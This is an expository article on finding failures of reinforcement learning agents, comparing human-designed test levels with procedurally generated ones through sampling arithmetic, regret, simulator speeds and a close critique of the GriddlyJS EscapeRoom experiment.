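# Human-designed and procedurally generated environments for finding failures of reinforcement learning agents

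## Agents, levels and generators

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers mostly train and test agents in simulations, such as mazes, video games and models of walking robots. An algorithm usually lays out the mazes and terrains at random, because it can produce any number of them with almost no effort. Some researchers propose that people lay out some of them instead, to make the agent fail, much as people already write trick questions for language models. It is an open question whether people would find failures that the algorithm misses.

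Hand-designed tests are attractive because an agent trained on random mazes might reach the goal in nearly every new one, over thousands of tries, yet run out of time in a hand-drawn maze that is no larger and easy to walk through. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports a result close to this. Agents were trained on mazes with up to 25 randomly placed blocks, then tested in human-designed mazes, where only reaching the goal earns reward. Their average reward in SixteenRooms was 0.9, against 1.0 for the best training method in the comparison. They averaged 0.2 in Labyrinth and 0.0 in both Maze and Maze2.

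In the same experiments, the agents averaged only 0.3 on PerfectMaze, where a different algorithm generates a new maze for every attempt, so generated mazes can expose their failures too. When Jiang and colleagues raised the block budget from 25 to 50, agents trained on random mazes solved almost all the test mazes, so at least part of the failure came from that one setting. Whether people find failures that a generator misses therefore depends on the particular generator.

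An environment is a simulated world with fixed rules. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then changes and produces a numerical reward. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as one maze layout, with the rules held fixed. The solve rate is the share of levels or episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. Return and solve rate are not interchangeable, since a slow success may have a lower return than a quick one, so the 0.2 on Labyrinth need not mean one success in five.

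### From fixed games to generated levels

For years the standard test in the field was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. Researchers scored an agent on the same game it had trained on, and the game presented near-identical situations every time, so an agent could score well by memorizing actions. A program called Brute searches for a good fixed sequence of button presses and never looks at the screen. It beat the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games, as Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) recount in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Testers usually responded by adding noise to disrupt memorized sequences. They started the agent from a random position, or made its actions "sticky", so that the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the new one.

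Zhang and colleagues tested whether noise also exposes agents built on neural networks and found that it mostly doesn't. They made a maze game that generates each level from a seed, a number that fixes all the generator's random choices, and they used different seeds for training and testing. In the simplest mazes, agents reached the maximum reward of 2.1 on their training levels whether they had 10 levels or 10,000. On new levels from the same generator, agents trained on 10 levels averaged −0.1, those trained on 100 averaged 1.2, and those trained on 10,000 averaged 2.1.

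A harsher version of the experiment made each object in each training level good or bad at random, so an agent could score well only by memorizing which was which. Agents still scored very close to the maximum on 1,000 such levels. Random starts and sticky actions barely lowered the memorizing agents' scores on mazes they had trained on, so it took tests on unseen mazes to distinguish them from agents that generalized.

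*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) reports the same thing in a small version of the video game Zelda. An agent trained on one level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level but did worse than random play on three of the game's four other levels.

Their solution was a procedural generator, an algorithm that produces levels, usually from a random seed. The one for Zelda creates a maze with a standard algorithm, removes some walls at random, puts the player on a random empty tile, places a key and an exit door far from the player, and then adds enemies, also at a distance. Justesen and colleagues' generators for four games could each produce between 10⁸ and 10²⁴ different levels, depending on the difficulty setting. Training on a new random level in each episode is called domain randomization.

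The practice spread with the Procgen Benchmark, a set of 16 generated games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in an Atari game. These agents got through the first several levels and looked competent, but when the order was random, they proved to have "learned almost nothing" about the game's levels in general.

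Justesen and colleagues pointed out that an agent can overfit to the level generator, meaning to whatever its levels have in common, as well as memorize individual levels. Testing on separate levels catches memorization, but an agent that has overfit to the generator still scores well if the test levels come from that same generator. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separate tests on new levels from the training distribution from tests on out-of-distribution levels, which are unlike any the training generator is likely to produce. They also object to benchmarks in which the seed is the only control. With such a benchmark, a tester can generate more levels but can't choose what kind, and can measure little beyond the overall average.

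The gap between the two sorts of test persists in current work, though unevenly. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained simulated four-legged robots by domain randomization. One robot crossed 84.5% of fairly mild random terrains but only 52.5% of a separate set of stairs, slopes, trenches and similar structures. Some of that drop may be due as much to rougher ground as to unfamiliar ground. Another robot, Barkour, crossed 20.9% of the random terrains and 22.3% of the structures, so unfamiliar levels do not always lower the score.

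### Four ways to choose a test level

The toy maze below has seven rows and seven columns. The agent starts at A and must reach G, and each # is a wall. Suppose the generator keeps A and G fixed and scatters nine walls at random over the other 47 cells, and the agent has learned a crude policy of stepping toward the goal, sidestepping up or down when a wall is in the way, and never turning back.

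```
. . . . . . .
. . # # # . .
. . . . # . .
A . . . # . G
. . . . # . .
. . # # # . .
. . . . . . .
```

A person sees at once that the way leads around the outside, in twelve moves. The agent walks into the pocket and stays there.

A tester could look for such a level by drawing thousands of levels at random from the generator, running the agent on each, and recording the solve rate. Most of these levels contain scattered single walls, and the agent steps around them.

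In machine search, a program takes a random level, moves one wall, runs the agent again, and keeps the change if the agent took longer. After enough rounds, it may well build a pocket. An adaptive generator applies the same idea during training, using the agent's results to choose or build the next levels.

When people design levels without seeing the agent, they draw a spiral or a set of rooms because that is what a maze looks like to a person. Labyrinth and SixteenRooms are in effect levels of this sort, because researchers reuse the same small set for one agent after another, as Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) did in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*.

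Designers can get feedback by watching the agent attempt a level while they build it. A designer might add one wall and see the agent step around it, then try a shallow notch and see it get stuck. The designer could then deepen the notch into a pocket to see whether the agent backs out. In *GriddlyJS*, Bamford, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this in a web browser, by analogy with Dynabench, a platform where people write questions to fool language models.

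A comparison of hand-drawn levels with random ones can easily confound who made a level with how much information about the agent went into it. A designer who never saw the agent has no more information about it than a random generator. If a designer who watches the agent beats random sampling, the cause could be human insight or just the feedback. The natural comparison for such a designer is machine search, which also receives each result.

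### Failures, weaknesses and unfair levels

A failure is one episode in which the agent does not reach the intended goal on a solvable level. A weakness is a cause that many failures share. In the toy maze, getting stuck in the drawn pocket is a failure, and never turning back is the weakness that causes it.

The generator is far less likely to reproduce the person's exact level than to expose the weakness behind it. There are about 1.4 billion ways to place nine walls on 47 cells, so the generator will essentially never produce that exact drawing. But three walls are enough to trap this agent if one is ahead of it, one above and one below. Roughly one random level in seventy has a notch like that somewhere on the straight line from A to G. If the person drew ten more pockets, they would add ten failures but reveal no new weakness.

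Solvability needs care too. If a wall cuts the grid in two, the agent has not failed at anything. Researchers often handle this with regret, the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the agent gets. Mead and colleagues write it, for a policy π on a level θ, as

Regret(π, θ) = U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ),

where U is the expected return and π\* is the best possible policy for that level. If only the goal earns reward, an unsolvable level gives zero for both terms and so has no regret.

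The best policy is usually unknown, and the substitutes for it are better suited to training than to finding failures. Mead and colleagues count a level as "approximately unsolvable" if the agent has never solved it, and give it a score of zero. This sensibly avoids wasting training time, but it would also exclude the pocket, which this agent never solves. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tried ranking levels by how often the agent failed on them. This worked well when they sampled only solvable levels, and badly otherwise, because impossible levels ranked highest. Even with good generators, some doubt remains about which levels are solvable. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of Procgen levels are, so an agent that loses on half a percent of levels might be losing only on impossible ones. A person who draws a level can confirm that it is solvable by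 playing it through.

Some levels are hard without being adversarial. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, tested agents trained on a 15-by-15 grid in generated 101-by-101 mazes, where the agent sees only its surroundings and has to remember where it has been. Agents trained with domain randomization had a solve rate of 4%, and those trained with the best method reached 8%. A person would find these mazes hard too. An adversarial level is a solvable level that someone chose or built because they expected a particular agent to fail on it, and it can be trivial for everyone else.

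Exact regret is high on both the giant maze and the pocket, so it does not separate them. A common approximation separates them somewhat better. PAIRED, a training method that Jiang and colleagues build on, trains a second agent and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. Both agents would probably fail on the giant maze, so its estimated regret would be near zero, while the pocket's would be high if the second agent had learned to turn back.

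### What a generator can miss

When a generator reportedly misses a failure, it may never produce the level that exposes the failure, may produce it too rarely for anyone to see, or may have produced it without anyone noticing.

A generator may be unable to produce some levels, however long it samples. Jiang and colleagues trained car-racing agents on generated tracks, each drawn as a curve through at most 12 control points. They then tested the agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which no set of 12 points can describe. Similarly, the toy maze's generator can never produce a drawing with ten walls.

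Random levels can miss a failure when the levels that would expose it are rare. Mead and colleagues added a locked door and a key to their random mazes. In most of the resulting levels, the agent can ignore the key and treat the door as a wall, because another route leads to the goal. The door blocks the only route in a very small share of levels. An agent that never learned to use keys could therefore have an excellent solve rate on random levels, and levels that would expose this failure become even harder to sample as the grid grows.

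Testers also miss failures in data they already have. Rutherford and colleagues found that several training methods for JaxNav, a navigation task, had similar average success across randomly generated levels but differed on the worst ones. However, picking out the levels with the worst results can mistake bad luck for difficulty. Gilewicz and colleagues give an example with 2,000 levels, where the agent has a 50% chance of solving each one. After four episodes per level, the worst-looking quarter has an observed solve rate of 19%, though no level is harder than any other. They avoid this error by ranking levels on one batch of episodes and scoring them on another. This only gives the tester a list of failures, and someone still has to work out what the failed levels have in common.

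These possibilities call for different remedies. If the generator cannot produce a level, a person or a different algorithm has to make it. If the generator produces the level only rarely, a larger sample or a search may be enough to find it. If the generator did produce a level on which the agent failed, but nobody examined the failure, a careful reading of the existing results might reveal the same weakness that a person would find using a level editor.

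## Which failures random generation can reach, and at what cost

Suppose a weakness makes the agent fail on a random level with probability p. If the generator draws each level independently, the chance that the weakness causes no failure in n levels is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np reaches about 3. A tester therefore needs about 3/p levels for a 95% chance of seeing the agent fail at least once. In the toy maze, where roughly one random level in seventy has a notch that traps the agent, that is about 210 levels. Stopping at 70 levels, or 1/p, leaves a 37% chance of seeing no failure.

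Random testing can take many episodes to find a good agent's failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated human body standing, and the median agent of five fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing it for 300,000 episodes, more than its training took, would still have a 6.5% chance of missing every fall. (If p is the probability of failure per trial, the paper's appendix puts the chance of missing a failure after 2/p trials above 50%, but the formula (1 − p)^(2/p) gives about 13.5% for small p.) Uesato and colleagues also consider a company for which a single crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be 95% confident that its car crashes less than once per 100 million miles, the company would need about 300 million test miles without a crash.

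In this calculation, p combines the chance of drawing a level where the agent can fail with the chance that it fails there. If one level in 1,000 contains a certain trap and the agent falls into it half the time, p is 1 in 2,000. The calculation also requires that each level is a fresh draw and that the tester notices each failure, and tests on real robots can violate both conditions. *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) tests robot arms without tidying up between attempts, so each attempt starts from the scene that the previous one left. A thousand such scenes are probably less varied than a thousand fresh ones. An AI model grades the videos by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot grasped the marker. It agreed with human graders on 90.7% of these judgments. When it is wrong, it tends to answer yes though the robot did not succeed, so the tester misses some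 failures.

### Counting tiles

One way to estimate p for a human-made level is to count the tiles that have to be right. Suppose a puzzle requires 20 specific tiles, and a generator draws every tile independently, with probability 0.2 of getting each required tile right. The probability of getting all 20 right at a given position is 0.2²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. If the puzzle fits in 100 positions on the map, it appears in about one level in 10¹². At 1,000 levels a second, generating it once would take about 30 years on average, and a 95% chance of generating it would take about 90 years.

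Small changes to the puzzle greatly change how long random generation takes to produce it. If only ten of the tiles matter to the agent, the relevant part of the puzzle appears about once in 98,000 levels, and the average wait is less than two minutes. If all 20 matter but either of two kinds of tile would work in each place, the probability per tile doubles to 0.4 and the average wait falls to 15 minutes. Anyone making this argument therefore has to know which tiles the weakness depends on, which is hard to tell from the drawing.

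Simple levels can also be very improbable. If each tile is a wall with probability 0.2, an empty ten-by-ten room appears at a given spot about twice in ten billion levels. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied agents whose average scores on generated mazes matched human scores. By optimizing the structure of the mazes, they found "surprisingly simple mazes" in which the agents never reached the goal.

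Multiplying the probabilities of single tiles is valid only if the tiles are independent, and in many generators they are not. Crafter, a simplified 2D relative of Minecraft introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021), lays out lakes, grassland and mountains on a 64-by-64 grid using "locally smooth" noise, random values that change gradually from one tile to the next. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) includes code for a generator of this kind. The generator computes the noise for water on a grid 16 times coarser than the map and puts water wherever the value exceeds a threshold, so a tile next to water is probably water too.

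This can make a probability estimated by counting tiles too low or too high. Suppose that water covers a fifth of the map, and that each further tile of a four-by-five pond is water with probability 0.95 once the tiles before it are. The pond then fills a given spot with a probability of about 7.5%, whereas independent tiles would give 10⁻¹⁴. Smooth noise hardly ever alternates from tile to tile, so a checkerboard of water and grass is even rarer than multiplying the tile probabilities suggests. Within a forest, Hafner's generator gives every location the same chance of having a tree, so multiplying works better there.

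Bamford and colleagues made their random levels with a modified version of Crafter's generator, in which tiles depend on one another. A simple tile count therefore can't support their claim that human-made levels are "exponentially unlikely" to come from it, though the claim is probably true of the exact layouts. The dependence makes p hard to calculate by hand, but the formula (1 − p)ⁿ still holds because it only requires the levels to be independent of one another. Unless the pattern is extremely rare, a tester can estimate p by generating a few million levels and counting how many contain the pattern, without running the agent.

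### Unlikely levels and missed weaknesses

Any exact level is unlikely, including the ones that the generator does produce, and in the toy maze the generator can expose the agent's weakness without ever reproducing the person's drawing. The improbability of a human-made level is therefore no evidence that random testing would miss the weakness it exposes. The relevant quantity is a sum over all levels θ,

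p = Σ P(θ) f(θ),

where P(θ) is the probability that the generator produces the level and f(θ) is the probability that the weakness makes the agent fail there. Each term can be minute while the sum is large, if enough different levels trigger the same weakness.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides a case where random generation does not miss a weakness even though the levels that expose it are unlikely. An agent earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the agent may learn to go to the corner instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed in levels with the cheese elsewhere, at rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents trained by domain randomization kept the wrong goal until the rate was around 1 in 10.

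Suppose a person exposes this weakness by drawing a maze with the cheese in the center. The generator will practically never produce that exact maze. But if one level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, about 3,000 random levels give a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is one in 100,000, the same chance requires about 300,000 levels, which takes five minutes at 1,000 levels a second. Finding a failure would take somewhat more levels, because the agent sometimes runs into the cheese on its way to the corner.

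An agent can meet such levels in training and keep the weakness, even though a tester needs only one of them to find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain this with a short proof. An agent that always heads for the corner loses reward only on levels where the cheese is somewhere else. If those make up a thousandth of the levels, and the return on any level is at most 1, the agent's average return is at most 0.001 below the best possible. Training that stops within that distance of the optimum can leave the wrong goal in place. A tester who lists failed episodes instead of averaging over them can still spot the problem. The same reasoning suggests that weaknesses that survive long training on random levels tend to have a small p, because common weaknesses lower the average return more and training is more likely to remove them.

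The inference holds when the generator cannot produce any level that triggers the weakness. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to head right, and when the coin was somewhere else, they generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. For the training generator, P(θ) is zero on every level that distinguishes "get the coin" from "go right", so p is zero and sampling from it never reveals the weakness.

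A person could expose this failure by moving the coin in a single level. The original generator could not, because it was not designed to vary the coin's position. Once someone thinks of varying it, a generator can produce the test levels, as it did when Langosco and colleagues placed the coins at random.

### What the generator, the format and the rules allow

The mouse and coin cases differ in whether the generator can produce a level that reveals the failure. Of the levels it can't produce, some could be written by a person as levels of the same game, while others require a different game.

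A program's level format usually allows far more levels than its generator makes. In Griddly, the game engine behind Bamford and colleagues' editor, a level is a grid of characters, with a letter for each kind of object, so a designer can type in any arrangement. Generators often have a fixed limit on the number of walls, as in the toy maze, and adaptive generators can have one too. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023), the maze builder is a learning program trained to challenge the agent, but it gets at most 60 moves to place walls on a 13-by-13 grid, so it could never make a maze with 80 walls.

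A program that edits levels directly may get past such a limit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a training method that makes random changes to levels on which the agent has high regret. When these changes could move the cheese out of the corner, the method could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal, even though the original generator always put the cheese in the corner.

Some tests need new objects or rules. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. Rearranging the training mazes could not produce this test, because they contain neither a gem nor a red line. The result is also less clearly a failure, because training gave the agent no reason to prefer shape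 over color. Langosco and colleagues call it a case of the wrong goal only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. If an experiment lets people add objects but limits the generator to the old ones, the people's advantage may come entirely from that freedom.

### Sampling time against design time

When p is above zero, a person and a random sampler can both find the weakness eventually, so we can compare how long they take. Bamford and colleagues made 100 levels in roughly eight hours, or about 4.8 minutes per level. At an assumed 1,000 episodes a second, a sampler runs 288,000 episodes in 4.8 minutes. By the 3/p rule, that gives it at least a 95% chance of exposing a weakness that shows on at least one in 96,000 random levels.

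For a general comparison, let t be the time a person needs to design a level, h the chance that such a level exposes the weakness, and r the number of episodes that the simulator runs per unit of time. Each human-made level takes t to design and 1/r to run, and the person needs 1/h of them on average, so the expected time is (t + 1/r)/h. The sampler needs 1/p episodes on average, which take 1/(rp). The two times are equal when

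p = h / (rt + 1).

On average, the person finds the weakness sooner than the sampler if it is rarer than this, and later if it is more common. If every level the person makes exposes the weakness (h = 1), the break-even point is 1 in 288,000. If only one in ten does, the weakness has to be rarer than 1 in 2.9 million for the person to be faster. The eight-hour figure doesn't determine h, because it counts levels made rather than weaknesses found.

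Simulator speed changes the break-even point by several orders of magnitude. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two simulators of the same strategy game. On the same processor, the older one ran 8,800 steps a second and the newer one 684,000. The newer one reached 42.8 million on a single graphics processor (GPU). *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) reports speeds from 681 steps a second on a Pokémon server to 140 million for the game Pong on a GPU. The table converts these speeds into episodes of 500 steps, the limit Bamford and colleagues set, and assumes h is 1.

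| Where the agent runs | Episodes in 4.8 minutes | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|
| Physical robot arm, 23 attempts an hour | 1.8 | 1 in 3 |
| Pokémon server | 390 | 1 in 390 |
| Generals.io, older simulator | 5,100 | 1 in 5,100 |
| Assumed 1,000 episodes a second | 288,000 | 1 in 288,000 |
| Generals.io, new simulator, same processor | 394,000 | 1 in 394,000 |
| Generals.io, new simulator, one GPU | 25 million | 1 in 25 million |
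| Pong, one GPU | 81 million | 1 in 81 million |

The Generals.io speeds are for random moves, and a trained agent would be slower because it has to compute each move. Simulating detailed physics is also slow, and Uesato and colleagues' random testing took 77 hours on average to find one fall.

On physical robots, random testing can find only common weaknesses in a reasonable time. Sandhu and colleagues' system makes 23 attempts an hour at each robot station, compared with 14.8 when people reset the scene by hand. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rate, 500 episodes a day, with a robot that resets its own scene. At 23 attempts an hour, a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand weakness takes more than five days of continuous running. A person who can guess what will make the robot fail has a large advantage if arranging the objects on the table takes no longer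 than drawing a level.

The advantage shrinks if human attention is scarcer than robot time. Sandhu and colleagues cut active human work from four hours to five minutes per 100 attempts. In the 4.8 minutes a person would spend designing one test, they could supervise about 96 automatic attempts, so on this measure the break-even point is closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 3.

The formula also leaves out the time needed to examine failures, which matters most when the agent fails often for other reasons. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of random levels through ordinary clumsiness, and a more interesting weakness makes it fail on one level in 96,000. After 288,000 episodes, the sampler will have found about 14,400 failures, of which about three come from that weakness. A tester who watches the failures in random order, at ten seconds each, will need about ten hours to reach the first of the three.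 Someone who designed a level to test a particular suspicion knows what to look for when the agent fails on it. Simulation that takes little compute is therefore most useful when the agent seldom fails or when a program can sort the failures by cause.

Faster hardware does little for the 20-tile puzzle. At the GPU speed for Generals.io, a sampler would run about 86,000 episodes a second, cutting the average wait from 30 years to about four months. But each additional tile that the puzzle fixes makes it five times rarer, so fixing three more would cancel that gain.

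## The escape-room experiment with 100 human-made levels

The break-even formula depends on h, the chance that a human-made level exposes a weakness. Bamford and colleagues came closer to measuring h when they ran trained agents on their 100 human-made levels and on 100 random ones. The agents solved the random levels more often throughout training. However, the two sets differ in several ways, not only in who made them.

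The experiment demonstrated GriddlyJS, an editor that runs in a web browser. Researchers can use it to write the rules of a grid-based game, draw levels and watch a trained agent play them. The rules are in a text file that lists the game's objects and what happens when one acts on another. Under one rule, a player who interacts with a tree gets a unit of wood, and grass replaces the tree. To make a level, the designer picks objects from a menu and paints them onto a grid, which grows if they paint near its edge. They can then play the level with the keyboard on the same page.

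GriddlyJS does not train agents, so researchers train the agent elsewhere and convert its network to a format that a browser can run. A play button then starts the agent on the open level, so a designer can rerun the agent after each change to the level.

The editor also records people's play as a level and a list of actions, which anyone can replay. Bamford and colleagues recorded a solution to each of their 100 levels, which proves that all are solvable. They describe no such check for the random levels. If some of those were impossible, the agent's solve rate on random levels would be too low, and the true gap would be wider than measured.

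### The game and the training

The experiment used EscapeRoom, a simplified version of the game Crafter. Bamford and colleagues removed the monsters, weapons, hunger and sleep, which left 12 possible actions. The agent has to reach a cherry tree and eat from it, which ends the episode. Water, lava, stone or diamond may block the way, and the agent needs tools to get past them. It can collect wood and use a work table to make a wooden pickaxe, which lets it collect stone. With more materials, it can make a stone pickaxe and then an iron one, which cuts through diamond.

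When the agent places a stone on water or lava and picks it up again, walkable ground remains, so the agent can cross a lake of any width with a single stone. This rule matters for many of the human-made levels.

Eating from the cherry tree earns 10 points. Every other achievement, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, earns 1 point the first time the agent does it in an episode. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward loses about 1% of its value for each step of delay. A ten-step detour on the way to the tree lowers the value of the final 10 points by up to about one point, roughly the reward for one new achievement. An agent that is already close to the tree therefore gains little from stopping to practice with tools, unless the materials are very near.

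The modified Crafter generator adds one cherry tree to each natural-looking landscape. In most levels, the agent can walk to the tree. Occasionally the tree is harder to reach, such as when it is on an island, and the agent may have to build a bridge or chop down other trees. The random levels give the agent few other reasons to practice these skills.

Bamford and colleagues trained their agents only on levels from this generator. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They ran the training with 10 random seeds, for 50 million steps each. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so each run included at least 100,000 episodes. At regular intervals, they saved a copy of the agent and tested it on the 100 human-made levels and 100 random ones.

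The designers say they drew the levels before training the agents. They knew the game and its generator well but had not watched these agents fail. In this respect the levels resemble Labyrinth and SixteenRooms more than traps that someone might build while watching the agent play.

The results are two curves of solve rates over training. Bamford and colleagues describe the rate on random levels as "significantly higher", but their text gives neither the rates nor a statistical test. The graph also shows a standard deviation, presumably across the 10 training runs, which measures how much the result depends on luck in training. Every run faced the same 100 human-made levels, so the standard deviation doesn't measure how much the result would change if other people had drawn them.

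### Two of the levels

Bamford and colleagues describe the solutions to six of their levels in detail. Level 1 is a plain maze where the agent only has to reach the tree, while the other five require tools.

In Level 30, the agent starts in the top left corner. It has to collect wood and make a wooden pickaxe at the work table to clear stones out of its way. It then has to cross water by placing a stone, picking it up, stepping forward and placing it again. Each step is straightforward to someone who knows the rules. But the agent earns the final 10 points only if it completes all of them, whereas in training it could usually earn those points by walking.

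Level 100 has a harder trick, which depends on how the agent turns. The agent can only place a stone on the tile it is facing, and it turns by trying to move. If it tries to move into water, it turns toward the water and stays where it is, but if it tries to move into lava, the episode ends. To place a stone on lava, the agent therefore has to arrive beside it already facing it.

The sketch below is a minimal version of this problem, not a copy of the level. The agent, A, has a pickaxe and one stone. G is the cherry tree, L is lava, ~ is water, and the agent can't remove any #.

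```
# # # # #
~ . L L G
# A # # #
```

The agent moves up one tile, which puts the lava on its right. Pressing right would kill it, so it presses left, which turns it toward the water. It places the stone there, picks it up and steps onto the new ground. It then presses right, which moves it back to the middle tile, facing the lava. From there it can place the stone on the lava, pick it up and move forward, then do the same with the second lava tile. The solution takes 13 actions, and the first few lead away from the goal.

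The gaps along the path in level 100 serve the same purpose as the water tile in the sketch. Of the six levels, it is the best candidate for a failure that random testing would miss. A random level exposes this problem only if lava cuts off the tree and leaves no straight approach, which is probably much rarer than a tree on an island. Anyone who has died a few times while trying to turn toward lava could think of this design without knowing anything about the agent.

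### Why the human-made levels were harder

The agents may have done worse on the human-made levels because those levels were unfamiliar, because they required more steps and more tools, or because the designers had a good sense of what makes agents fail. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the last would be a distinctively human contribution to finding failures.

The random test levels came from the same generator as the training levels, but the human-made ones did not. Agents often do worse on unfamiliar levels even when no person drew them, as Jiang and colleagues' agents did on PerfectMaze. Bamford and colleagues had no second generator, so they could not compare the human-made levels with equally unfamiliar random ones.

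The difference in difficulty alone could produce a large gap. Suppose the agent can reach the tree on foot in 95 of the 100 random levels but in only 20 of the human-made ones. Suppose also that it solves 90% of the walkable levels in each set and none of the levels that require tools. It would then solve about 86 random levels and 18 human-made ones, even though it copes equally well with both kinds of terrain. It would also fail on 14 or 15 random levels, five of which require tools. A tester could discover the agent's weakness with tools by looking through those failures, without drawing any levels.

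These numbers are invented, because Bamford and colleagues do not report results for individual levels or for groups of similar ones. They published their levels and code, so someone could sort the levels by the tools they require and compare the solve rates. If the agents did much worse on human-made levels that require no tools than on random levels that also require none, the layouts would have to be part of the reason.

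Even then, some of the difficulty might come from the agent's limited view. In the copy of Crafter on which EscapeRoom is based, the agent sees only 7 by 9 tiles, and Bamford and colleagues mention neither a change to this for EscapeRoom nor any memory in the agent's network. A designer sees the whole level and can tell at a glance which corridor in Level 1 leads to the tree, but an agent with a small window and no memory may keep walking the same dead end until the episode ends. The recorded solutions show that the levels are solvable, but not that a person would find them easy with the agent's view.

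The number of failures is also a poor measure of the number of weaknesses. All five tool levels that Bamford and colleagues describe require the agent to make a wooden pickaxe, collect a stone and use it to cross water or lava. An agent that had never learned to do this would fail all five for the same reason. The full set of 100 may test many different skills, but an agent lacking only this one would also have a low solve rate if most of the levels required it.

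The designers had also built the game and were promoting the editor, so they knew the rules thoroughly and had a reason to make levels that look different from random ones. It is unclear how well other people would do. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey of methods that train agents on a sequence of tasks, describes a game in which players design exercises for a team of simulated combat robots. Experts designed exercises that taught the robots sophisticated tactics, but the survey leaves open whether players who don't know the game could do the same.

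Bamford and colleagues conclude that procedural generation has trouble producing the structures from which an agent could learn to handle human-made levels. They call this a significant limitation that human-made levels don't have. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that this generator rarely produces levels where tools are necessary. A programmer could change that by surrounding every cherry tree with water. The agent would then need a bridge in every level and would meet the problem in Level 30 thousands of times during training.

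Their conclusion is more convincing for the longest puzzles. In Level 95, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to clear the diamond in front of the tree. To make one, it has to cross water to get stone, make a stone pickaxe to collect iron, and cross lava for the last piece of stone. A generator would have to place each material where the agent can reach it in time, without leaving a shortcut. Bamford and colleagues point out that generators tuned for unusual levels often produce unsolvable ones, while those tuned for valid levels tend to produce similar ones. A person can avoid both problems by thinking of a solution first and building the level around it.

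They also did not train an agent with an adaptive generator, even though they write, before presenting the results, that they do not expect agents trained on purely random levels to do well on human-made ones without it. The experiment confirmed that agents trained on random levels do not do well on human-made ones, but it did not test whether an adaptive generator would help. If the generator had learned to put trees on islands, much of the gap might have disappeared.

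### Training on the levels that beat the agent

Bamford and colleagues meant the experiment as the first step of a longer procedure. Researchers would train an agent on random levels, test it on new human-made ones, add the hardest of these to its training levels, then train it again and ask people for another set. The recorded solutions would ensure that every added level is solvable. Because the agent runs in a web page, strangers could take part without installing anything. Bamford and colleagues did not try the procedure, but they expected it to make agents significantly more robust, as similar procedures had done for language models.

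In 2022, GriddlyJS did not store users' levels on a server, though its makers planned to add this. A researcher who wanted levels from strangers would have had to build the storage first. Training also took place outside the browser, so every round would have required exporting the new levels, training the agent and converting it again.

The number of levels needed for training is another problem. At 4.8 minutes each, people would need 800 hours to draw the 10,000 training levels that some Procgen games required. With only a few dozen human-made levels in its training set, an agent might memorize the layouts and keep the weakness. A person who finds a weakness could avoid this by changing the generator to produce many levels of the same kind, but then most of the training levels would come from the generator. One level may be enough for someone who only wants to find failures.

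A limited search of work published up to December 2026 found no study that carried out the procedure. *Quality Diversity in the Amorphous Fortress (QD-AF)* (2023), which cites GriddlyJS, instead uses an evolutionary algorithm to create games that run without a player. *PlayTrain* (2026), which cites the underlying Griddly engine, trains agents on JavaScript games written by language models. It includes a study with human participants, but they played the games rather than designing levels to defeat an agent.

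In *Human Decision Makings on Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Difficulty Adjustment* (2022), people act as teachers by adjusting the difficulty of an agent's training environment as it learns. A level on which the agent always fails is useless to them, whereas a tester would want to keep it. The same paper cites an experiment in which a robot learned to grasp objects more reliably by training against a human adversary. This is some evidence that human opposition can improve an agent, although the person in that experiment opposed the robot directly and did not design levels.

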